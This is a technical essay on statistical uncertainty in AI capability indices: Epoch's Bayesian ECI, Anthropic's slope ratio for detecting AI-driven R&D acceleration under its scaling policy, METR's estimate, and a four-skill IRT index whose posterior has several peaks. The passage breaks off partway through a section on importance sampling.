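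A diagonal mass matrix, the default in PyMC, can only rescale each parameter separately. If two parameters each have a standard deviation of one and a correlation of 0.99, their posterior is a slanted ridge with a standard deviation of 1.41 along its length and 0.10 across it. The steps must be small enough for the narrow direction, so the particle needs many of them to travel along the ridge. A dense mass matrix includes the correlations and makes the ridge effectively round.

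With the diagonal matrix, Epoch AI needed about 12,000 draws in each of four chains. It now runs the sampler in two stages:

1. A pilot run with a diagonal matrix makes 1,000 tuning steps and 1,000 draws per chain. Epoch uses these draws to estimate the correlations.
2. The main run uses a dense matrix built from those correlations, with 500 tuning steps and 1,000 draws per chain.

Counting the pilot and all the tuning, this comes to 14,000 iterations across the four chains, compared with 48,000 draws before.

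The dense matrix, like a Laplace fit, describes the posterior covariance, but the pilot run estimates it from draws instead of curvature. If the posterior were exactly Gaussian, the two estimates would agree apart from sampling noise, and an analyst could skip the pilot and build the mass matrix from the Hessian. In a Laplace fit, an error in the covariance directly changes the published interval, whereas in MCMC it only slows the sampler, which still computes the exact posterior density at each point. The pilot can therefore be short and fairly inaccurate.

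Epoch AI accepts a fit only if it has no divergences, a bulk effective sample size of at least 400 for every parameter and an R-hat of at most 1.01. These thresholds are close to what Vehtari and colleagues recommend. If the main run fails, Epoch repeats it with up to 16,000 draws per chain, and as a last resort it returns to the diagonal matrix with up to 32,000. With 400 independent draws, the sampling error at each end of a 90% interval is about a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation, or roughly 0.2 ECI points for a leading AI model, but a bulk effective sample size of 400 doesn't guarantee this precision in the tails.

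### Why some intervals are lopsided

An AI model that is too strong for most benchmarks scores close to 100% on them, and such scores rule out low capabilities better than high ones. On ARC-AGI, the expected score is 88% at an ECI of 155, 95.5% at 160 and 98.4% at 165. An observed score of 95.5% is therefore 7.5 percentage points above the score expected at 155 but only 2.9 points below the score expected at 165. Scores near zero have the opposite effect, so the intervals for weak AI models tend to extend further down.

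Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, but they gave no interval. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table shows the bootstrap intervals that Epoch AI published in September for earlier AI models.

| AI model | ECI | 90% interval | Points below the estimate | Points above the estimate |
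|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The intervals for the strongest AI models in the table are only slightly lopsided, probably because Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's interval has become more symmetric. It extended 2.5 points below the estimate and 4.4 above in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, compared with 1.8 below and 2.0 above by September 2026. New benchmarks can take time to help, though. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have done well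 on them yet.

Perfect scores cause a separate problem. The beta density can be zero or infinite at exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes any score above 99.9% to 99.9%. In METR's curve, an AI model that passes everything has no finite best estimate. In Epoch's model, the best estimate is finite but depends on the cut-off. With σᵦ = 0.1, the expected score that best fits a single perfect result is 98.8%, or 99.3% if the cut-off is 99.99%. That difference equals 2.3 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 6 on one with WeirdML's. An AI model's other scores reduce this effect, and Epoch only includes AI models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters in practice.

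### Two models with no interval

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch sets them to 130 and 150 in every draw. This does not mean that their capabilities are known exactly. Their uncertainty becomes part of every other AI model's interval, since the conversion from the raw scale is

ECI = 130 + 20(C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

Comparing an AI model with an anchor therefore requires only the model's own interval. In September, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. That interval includes GPT-5's score of 150, so the data did not establish which of the two was more capable.

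Errors in the anchors have a larger effect on scores far from them. If each AI model's raw capability has an independent error equivalent to one ECI point, a model at 140, halfway between the anchors, has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and one at 174 has a standard deviation of 2.7. The uncertainty is larger at 174 because the anchors that set the scale are only 20 points apart, and 174 is 44 points above the lower one.

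Two AI models near 174 share most of this extra error, and the shared part cancels when we subtract one score from the other. In the example, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they are three points apart, the probability that the higher-scoring one is more capable is 98%. Treating the two published intervals as independent would give 78%. Calculating the correct figure requires the joint draws, which Epoch's Bayesian model provides.

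The September intervals show signs of a shared error. Every AI model between 127 and 133, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has an interval that extends at least twice as far down as up. This is likely because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is anchored at 130, so when it does better than usual in a bootstrap sample, the scores of all its neighbours fall.

### What a Laplace fit would get right

Epoch does not compare its results with a Laplace fit in its documentation, but we can roughly estimate the error of such a fit from the published intervals. If we keep the width of GPT-5.5 Pro's interval and centre it on the estimate, both ends move down by 0.2 points, which is about the sampling error that Epoch's MCMC rules allow. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 0.2 points is about five days of progress.

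For Qwen3-Max, the same calculation gives an interval of 135.2 to 152.4, whose upper end is more than five points below the bootstrap's. If a developer had promised extra safety tests for any AI model whose interval reached 155, only the bootstrap interval would trigger them. However, the bootstrap's upper end may be too high. When Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, no AI model on the index scored above 150, so a capability of 158 is hard to believe. If Epoch resampled individual scores, each score would be missing from about 37% of the samples, and an AI model with few informative results could sometimes lose the ones that limit its estimated capability. A long MCMC run on the same data would show how much of the upper tail is real.

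A Laplace fit would also capture the correlations that matter for comparisons. As with METR's 80% horizons, the analyst should convert each draw to the ECI scale separately, because the conversion divides by the distance between the anchors, which is uncertain.

The spread of the slopes, τ, is more troublesome, for the same reason as in Eight Schools. Epoch's prior on τ keeps the joint density from growing without limit as τ shrinks to zero, but by a rough calculation, the density with 41 benchmarks still has a false peak near τ = 0.00002, where all the slopes are practically equal. The real slopes clearly differ, so an optimiser that starts from reasonable values would probably find an ordinary peak instead. INLA's grid over τ would be safer.

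Changes to the data and method have moved scores by much more than 0.2 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page updated after the switch to MCMC, gives GPT-5.2 a score of 155, up from 153.3 in September. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 150.0 to 152 and overtook GPT-5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. New benchmark results probably explain part of this, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so an AI model's score can change even when its own results do not.

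The largest error may come from summarising an AI model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The beta likelihood treats these deviations as independent noise. If an AI model's deviations on five programming benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the five scores give as much information about general capability as 1.7 independent ones, so the interval is too narrow.

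In September 2026, Barry and Jaeho Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. The six-point gap between the two skills is about as wide as the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised AI model can be very capable in its own field despite a low ECI. An AI model trained mainly for hacking could therefore stay below a safety threshold based on the general index, however accurately Epoch computed its interval.

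## Anthropic's slope ratio and the question of acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research and development. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, introduced a measure of acceleration called the slope ratio.

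### Two lines through the best scores

The slope ratio uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic fits it to about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The calculation has four steps:

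1. Compute an AECI score for each Claude model, using the thinking and effort settings that give the highest score.
2. Keep only the models that set a new record when they came out.
3. Choose a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6. Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because the same jump takes place over a shorter period.

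Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the slope ratio depends heavily on the exact dates. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the earlier slope at 13.6 points a year from eight models and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview gained 8.1 points in two months, 3.6 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.4.

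The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic describes its error bars as "quite large". It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. To test the ratio, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It reports that the ratio was relatively stable, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

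### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It argues that if overall progress has not sped up, then AI cannot have sped it up. If progress has sped up, the cause could still be more staff or more computing power, so Anthropic has to investigate further.

The first half of this argument has a gap, because AI could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic later said that internal use of its models was a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress. In that case, AI would be contributing to progress even if the slope ratio were 1.

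In April the ratio was above 1, so the question was what had caused the bend. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the people involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research, done without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but kept the details confidential.
- The slope shows what happened while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview. Any help from AI would have come from earlier models.
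- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- Several early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The third reason depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If progress grows as a power of productivity, and doubling the rate of progress takes a 40-fold productivity uplift, the exponent is 0.19 and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. With an exponent of 0.4, the same uplift would speed it up by a factor of 1.7.

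Anthropic gave most weight to its daily experience with Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

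### A faster trend or a single jump

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was only 1.0 point above the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz saw this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its larger size. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so it did not affect the slope ratio.

The Opus 4.7 card also corrected a mistake in the first AECI chart. Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the chart gave the score of 130 to the newer one instead of the original, as Barry notes in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The correction changed the published scores but not the slope ratio, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

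Barry used the corrected scores to predict METR time horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. These predictions imply that the horizon doubles roughly every four AECI points. A four-point error in a model's score would therefore double or halve its predicted horizon, even if the relationship between score and horizon were exact.

The next table shows how scores changed between the July card for Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.)

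| AI model | July score and 95% interval | September score and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

In July, Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio as a non-frontier model, although its score was nominally the highest so far. It would have counted under the April rule. Including it would probably have lowered the later slope, because 0.8 points is only about three weeks of progress at the earlier rate.

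By September, Anthropic had changed its interpretation. Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about as much as other recent Mythos models, which suggested that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upwards once without speeding up later progress.

Soon after a jump, a two-line fit cannot distinguish the jump from a faster trend. Suppose progress continues at 13.6 points a year after a single jump of 5.8 points. A line from Opus 4.6 to the newest model gives a ratio of 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after a year, even though the underlying rate never changes. Distinguishing the two requires several later models and a statistical model that allows for both.

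### Intervals from subsets of benchmarks

Anthropic computes its AECI intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

If Anthropic draws each subset without replacement and makes no further correction, these intervals are probably about half as wide as they should be. Any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results are too similar. As a simplified example, suppose a score is the average of 50 benchmark results whose standard deviation is 10 points. Its standard error is 10/√50, or 1.41 points. The averages of random subsets of 40 results, drawn without replacement, have a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The ordinary bootstrap avoids this problem by drawing 50 results with replacement.

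Doubling the distance from the estimate to each end would widen the interval for Mythos 5.1 from 158–169 to about 154–176. With only 100 refits, each end also has a sampling error of about a quarter of the refits' standard deviation.

### Carrying the uncertainty through both stages

The slope ratio requires two fits, one to turn benchmark results into scores and another to draw lines through those scores. An ordinary line fit treats the scores as exact and estimates the slope's uncertainty from how far they scatter around the line. If the later line is fitted to only two models, it passes through both scores, so there is no scatter and the slope appears to have no uncertainty.

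The errors in different models' scores are also correlated. Between July and September, the refit lowered Mythos 5 by 1.8 points and Opus 5 by 1.4, so most of the change was common to both. Suppose two models came out two months apart and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The slope between them has a standard error of 21 points a year if the errors are independent, but only 9.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

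Posterior draws solve both problems. Each draw contains a score for every model. The analyst selects the record-setting models in that draw, fits the two lines, adds the uncertainty from the scatter around them, and divides the slopes. Repeating this for several thousand draws gives a distribution for the ratio. The draws can come from MCMC or a Laplace approximation, as long as each one samples all the scores jointly. Errors in the overall scale then cancel in the ratio, as the mistake in the first AECI chart did.

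Anthropic could do something similar with its 100 refits, after correcting for the overlap between subsets. The April card gives intervals for the scores but only the range across breakpoints for the ratio.

### An interval for a ratio

Even when the standard errors of both slopes are right, the interval for their ratio depends on the method used to compute it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the earlier slope is 14 points a year with a standard error of 2, the later slope is 35 with a standard error of 10, and the errors are independent and Gaussian. The ratio is 2.5.

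The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. It gives a standard error of

2.5 × √((2/14)² + (10/35)²) = 0.80,

and a 95% interval of 0.93 to 4.07, which includes 1, or no acceleration.

Fieller's method avoids the approximation. For each candidate ratio r, it checks whether the later slope minus r times the earlier slope is consistent with zero. The interval contains every r for which

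(35 − 14r)² ≤ 1.96²(10² + 2²r²).

Fieller's method gives an interval of 1.07 to 4.36 for the ratio r, which excludes 1. The method recomputes the standard error for each candidate ratio, as the Wilson interval does for a pass rate. At r = 1, the slopes differ by 21 with a standard error of √104, or 10.2, so the difference is 2.06 standard errors from zero. The delta method in effect uses the standard error at r = 2.5, which is 11.2, so the same difference is only 1.88 standard errors from zero.

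Dividing the slopes draw by draw gives the same interval as Fieller's method here, because the earlier slope is almost certain to be positive. If it were 14 ± 8, zero would be plausible, and Fieller's interval would have no upper limit.

| Method and assumptions | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.93 to 4.07 |
| Delta method on the logarithm of the ratio | 1.34 to 4.68 |
| Fieller's method, or draws | 1.07 to 4.36 |
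| Fieller's method, slopes with a correlation of −0.5 | 0.95 to 4.90 |
| Fieller's method, both standard errors halved | 1.76 to 3.34 |

The fourth row matters because the two slopes are unlikely to be independent. If the lines meet at the breakpoint and the score there is too high, the earlier slope will be too steep and the later one too shallow. A correlation of −0.5 is enough to bring a ratio of 1 back into the interval. The last row shows that if both standard errors came from overlapping subsets and were not corrected, the interval would seem to rule out any acceleration below 76%.

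Choosing between the delta method and Fieller's method moves the lower end of the interval by 0.13, while Anthropic's choice of breakpoint moved the estimate from 1.86 to 4.3. The choice of method also barely changes the probability that the pace has doubled (a ratio above 2), which in the invented example is 73% with the delta method and 74% with draws.

Neither the choice of breakpoint nor the choice of interval method would by itself have changed Anthropic's judgement in April. All three breakpoints gave ratios well above 1, so Anthropic had to look for the cause with any of them, and it attributed the speed-up to human research. If the threshold had depended only on the overall pace, the breakpoint would have decided the result, since 1.86 is below a doubling and 4.3 is far above it. The delta method could cause a mistake earlier, if an evaluator saw an interval that included 1 and stopped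 investigating.

### METR's estimate and the present dispute

By November the estimates were much closer to the threshold. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

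METR's period starts well before Mythos Preview and covers a full year, so a single jump affects its estimate less than it affected Anthropic's April ratios. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw results for unreleased models and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold concerns only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. At 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, and METR's interval becomes 1.4 to 2.4. The data are therefore consistent with AI having either less than doubled or more than doubled the pace.

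In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. An estimate this close to 2 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2, and an interval would have made this clear to readers.

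METR agreed in a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's figure of 1.9. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but a model can cross the threshold by accelerating research without replacing the researchers.

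## A four-skill index with two answers

Epoch and Anthropic each summarise an AI model with a single capability score, which works badly when test-takers have very different strengths. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* placed groups of people on Epoch's scale as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI models used to score poorly, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Most groups had only two to four scores, too few to correct the ranking.

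In September 2026 the Lab replaced the single score with four. It used MCMC to fit a multidimensional IRT model, which gives each test-taker several ability scores.

### Four skills and nine groups of people

The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

The θ's are the test-taker's four abilities. The a's, called loadings, are positive numbers that determine how much each skill counts on that benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The Lab fixes the guessing floor g, which is 25% for a test with four options. Actual scores vary around the expected score with beta-distributed noise, which the Lab adopted from Barry's Bayesian version of the one-skill index.

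Because the skills add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the sampler did not converge.

The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to top performers and committees of experts. Their scores come from published studies. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, experts in the field scored 81%, and skilled people from other fields scored 22%, which is below chance.

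Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the model has to estimate four abilities.

The Lab named the skills after fitting the model, by looking at the benchmarks that depend mostly on one skill:

- Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: science and mathematics tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath.
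- Agentic Capabilities: long practical tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro.
- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests such as BoolQ.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) cautions that skills found this way are a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis the data could have rejected.

### Relabelling and rotating the skills

An example with two skills shows why such models have several peaks. Suppose a coding benchmark has loadings (1, 0) and a reasoning benchmark has loadings (0, 1), both with no guessing and a difficulty of zero. Model X, with abilities (2, 0), has expected scores of 88% on coding and 50% on reasoning. Model Y, with abilities (0, 2), has the reverse.

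If we swap the two skills everywhere, the coding benchmark becomes (0, 1) and X becomes (0, 2), but every expected score stays the same. The posterior therefore has two identical peaks, unless the prior treats the skills differently. Four skills can be ordered in 24 ways, which gives 24 peaks.

Averaging over both peaks would give X and Y the same abilities, (1, 1), although they are opposites. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020, *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*) point out that when a chain moves between such peaks, credible intervals for the loadings become meaningless, but the chain's predictions remain correct. They solve this by reordering the skills after sampling so that their order is consistent across draws.

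Rotation causes a different problem. Turning both axes by 45 degrees changes X to (1.41, 1.41) and the coding benchmark to (0.71, 0.71), but the weighted sum is still 2, so the expected score is still 88%. Every angle in between gives the same score, so the likelihood has a continuous ridge that is flat along its length. If the prior does not favour any angle either, the Hessian has no inverse and the Laplace approximation gives no interval. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (Suzuki, 2026) proves that, for pass/fail questions, four skills produce six independent flat directions from rotation. Other flat directions can remain even without rotations. If each question depends on a single skill, removing them takes at least three questions per skill.

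The Lab's positive loadings rule out many rotations, including the 45-degree turn in the example, which would give the reasoning benchmark loadings of (−0.71, 0.71). Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fix the axes more directly in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They choose "anchor" benchmarks in advance and allow each to depend on only one skill.

### Peaks that relabelling cannot remove

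Sparse data can also leave two solutions that assign different skills to the test-takers. Suppose the coding and reasoning benchmarks define the two skills, and we add a third benchmark, also with a difficulty of zero, whose loadings are unknown. Every AI model that took all three tests is equally good at both skills, so these models' results show only that the new benchmark's loadings add up to 1. Model Z took only the new benchmark and scored 88%.

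The table shows Z's most probable abilities under different loadings, assuming that Z's score is exact, each ability has a standard normal prior, and the loadings have a flat prior.

| Loadings of the new benchmark (coding, reasoning) | Z's most probable abilities | Relative posterior density |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 2.4, 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.8, 2.4 | 0.30 |
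| 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |

Z is either a strong coder or a strong reasoner. The density is lower between these two answers because Z would need to be well above average at both skills, which the prior makes unlikely.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards when a model's coding ability exceeds 1. At the first peak, Z almost certainly exceeds this limit. At the other peak, Z's score provides no information about its coding ability, so the probability that it exceeds the limit is the prior's 16%. With equal weight on both peaks, the overall probability is 58%. Testing Z on the coding benchmark would largely settle whether it exceeds the limit.

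### Six runs against four

When the Lab first fitted four skills, separate MCMC runs found different sets of skills. The Lab then added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of some human groups. For example, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill. The second is a mild expectation that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, and improves more when the time between releases is longer.

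| Version | Runs | Sets of skills found | Leave-one-out score compared with the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 10 | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three skills, both assumptions | 12 | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four skills, no ordering assumptions | 12 | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four skills, human ordering only | 12 | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four skills, both assumptions | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The human ordering alone did not make the runs agree or improve the predictions. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills, but they still split into two groups, one of six runs and one of four, that fit the scores equally well.

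Averaged over the nine human groups, estimated human ability was 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 1.58 higher on Legacy QA and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence in the four minority runs than in the majority. These differences are large, since the Lab treats an ability as well estimated when its standard deviation is below 0.33. Science abilities differed by only 0.04. Estimates of agentic ability also differed for 18 small or old AI models, but not for the leading ones. Both solutions probably fit because skills are added together, so higher abilities elsewhere can offset a lower agentic ability.

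| Comparison | Six majority runs | Four minority runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models and average people on Fluid Intelligence | AI models have probably passed them | AI models are still below them |
| Leading AI models and people on Agentic Capabilities | Level with skilled generalists around August 2026; past committees of experts by mid-2027 | Soon past every human group |

The Lab bases its main forecasts on the majority runs and reports the minority forecasts in an appendix. In the majority runs, leading AI models rank above every human group on science, with probabilities of 85% to 95%. If a government planned to require new safeguards once AI agents outperformed committees of experts, it would have much less time to prepare under the minority solution.

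### What each method reports

A Laplace fit to this model would describe only the solution the optimiser reached. Depending on the starting point, the result could be that AI models had passed average people on Fluid Intelligence or that they had not. The interval would not reflect the disagreement between the two solutions. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, warn that approximations based on a single peak understate uncertainty in this way.

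Separate MCMC chains can reveal both solutions. If the two groups of runs differ by two within-chain standard deviations on some parameter, R-hat is about 1.4, far above the limit of 1.01. Using ten runs was sensible. With only four, each with a 40% chance of reaching the minority solution, all would reach the same solution about 16% of the time.

However, the chains do not show how probable each solution is. Park (2026) explains in *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* that common samplers move well within a peak but rarely between peaks, so the share of draws at each peak is a poor estimate of its probability. The six-to-four split mainly reflects where the runs started. Four out of ten is also an imprecise estimate of how often new runs would reach the minority solution, with a 95% interval of 17% to 69% under a flat prior.

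Two peaks that fit the data equally well can also hold different amounts of probability, because a peak's probability depends on its width as well as its height. The nine human groups and 18 AI models have four abilities each, or 108 in total. If two peaks were equally high but one was 5% wider in each of 108 independent directions, the wider peak would hold about 190 times as much probability.

### Random restarts as a cheap detector

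An analyst using the Laplace approximation can look for other peaks by running the optimiser from many random starting points. The analyst then puts the skills in a consistent order and compares the fitted abilities and the answers to the main questions across runs. If one start in ten leads to a particular peak, thirty starts have about a 4% chance of missing it. Each start requires one optimisation, and the analyst computes a Hessian only for each distinct peak.

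*Pathfinder* (2021) automates a similar search. It runs many optimisations in parallel, builds Gaussian approximations along the way, and resamples draws from these approximations according to how well the draws match the posterior. The resampling can remove runs stuck at unimportant peaks or on plateaus.

Restarts can reveal several peaks, but they can't prove that there is only one, however many runs agree. Some peaks may also hold almost no probability. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that such peaks can trap MCMC chains too, but advises against discarding chains merely because they disagree. The analyst should first find out where the peaks come from and how well each fits the data.

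The Laplace approximation can also estimate each peak's weight, using the Hessian H at that peak. The weight is proportional to the peak's density divided by the square root of det(−H). But small errors in many parameters can add up. A factor-of-11 error, like the total mismatch in the 500-parameter test, would change two equal weights to 92% and 8%.

### Stacking and tempering

Stacking combines separate chains by choosing the weights that best predict left-out data. Yao and colleagues run many chains from scattered starting points, group those that agree, and estimate how well each group predicts each observation when that observation is left out. They then use these estimates to find the best weights. Running more chains at the same peak does not increase that peak's weight.

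Stacking weights are not posterior probabilities. In one of their examples, half the data came from each of two locations, but the fitted model allowed only one. The exact posterior put almost all its probability on one location, while stacking gave that location a weight of 0.52. Stacking predicted better because the model was wrong. It would help less with the four-skill index if both solutions predict nearly the same scores. Almost any weights would then predict equally well, so the probability that AI models have passed average people would remain undetermined.

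Tempering aims for the correct posterior weights by helping chains cross between peaks. Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each with the likelihood raised to a different power β between 0 and 1. If the likelihood between two peaks is e⁻²⁰ times its value at the top, a chain with β = 1 will almost never cross. At β = 0.05 the ratio is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and crossing is easy. Neighbouring chains regularly propose to swap positions, and the algorithm accepts a swap with probability

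min(1, (L(x₂)/L(x₁))^(β₁ − β₂)),

where L is the likelihood, x₁ and x₂ are the two positions, and β₁ is the larger power. Through these swaps, the chain with β = 1 visits both peaks in the right proportions.

Gallegos-Herrada, Leos-Barajas and Rosenthal (2026), in *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality*, applied this to a model of blue whale dives with 36 parameters and two peaks that relabelling could not remove. They used 12 values of β and ten runs of two million iterations each, which took four days, including time waiting for the computers. Across the runs, the smaller peak's weight averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.22.

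The four-skill index has far more unknowns, and Yao and colleagues doubt that tempering works in very large models. Tempering also works poorly when one peak is much wider than the other, because their relative weights can change greatly with β. Park's alternative confines each chain to the region around one peak, counts how often the chain proposes a move to another peak's region, and calculates the weights from those counts.

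New human scores on agentic benchmarks would probably help more than any of these methods, since the solutions differ most there and the Lab has only a handful of such scores.

### Predictive intervals that were too wide

The Lab also checked where each observed score fell within the distribution the model predicted for it. In a calibrated model, a tenth of the scores would fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many fell near the middle, so the Lab concluded that the model's predictive intervals were too wide.

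Some of this may come from the check itself, if the Lab used the same scores to fit the model and to test it. In an ordinary regression with four unknowns and six results, the results typically fall only about 45% of a predictive standard deviation from the fitted line. Testing the model on scores left out of the fit would be fairer.

Both solutions fit the observed scores equally well, so checking predictions against those scores cannot distinguish them. An interval computed from the majority of runs still leaves out the solution that the other runs found, so conclusions about people can be overconfident even when the predictive intervals are wide.

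## How to check a fast fit without trusting it

The most direct way to check a Laplace interval is to run MCMC on the same model, but an analyst who has time to do that has little need for the Laplace fit. Faster checks use the exact posterior density, which a computer can evaluate at any point, up to an unknown constant, even when drawing samples from the posterior is slow. An analyst can draw points from the Gaussian and compare the two densities at those points.

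### Importance sampling

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw K points from the Gaussian.
2. At each point, divide the exact posterior density by the Gaussian density. The result is that point's weight, w. The unknown constant multiplies every weight equally, so it doesn't matter.
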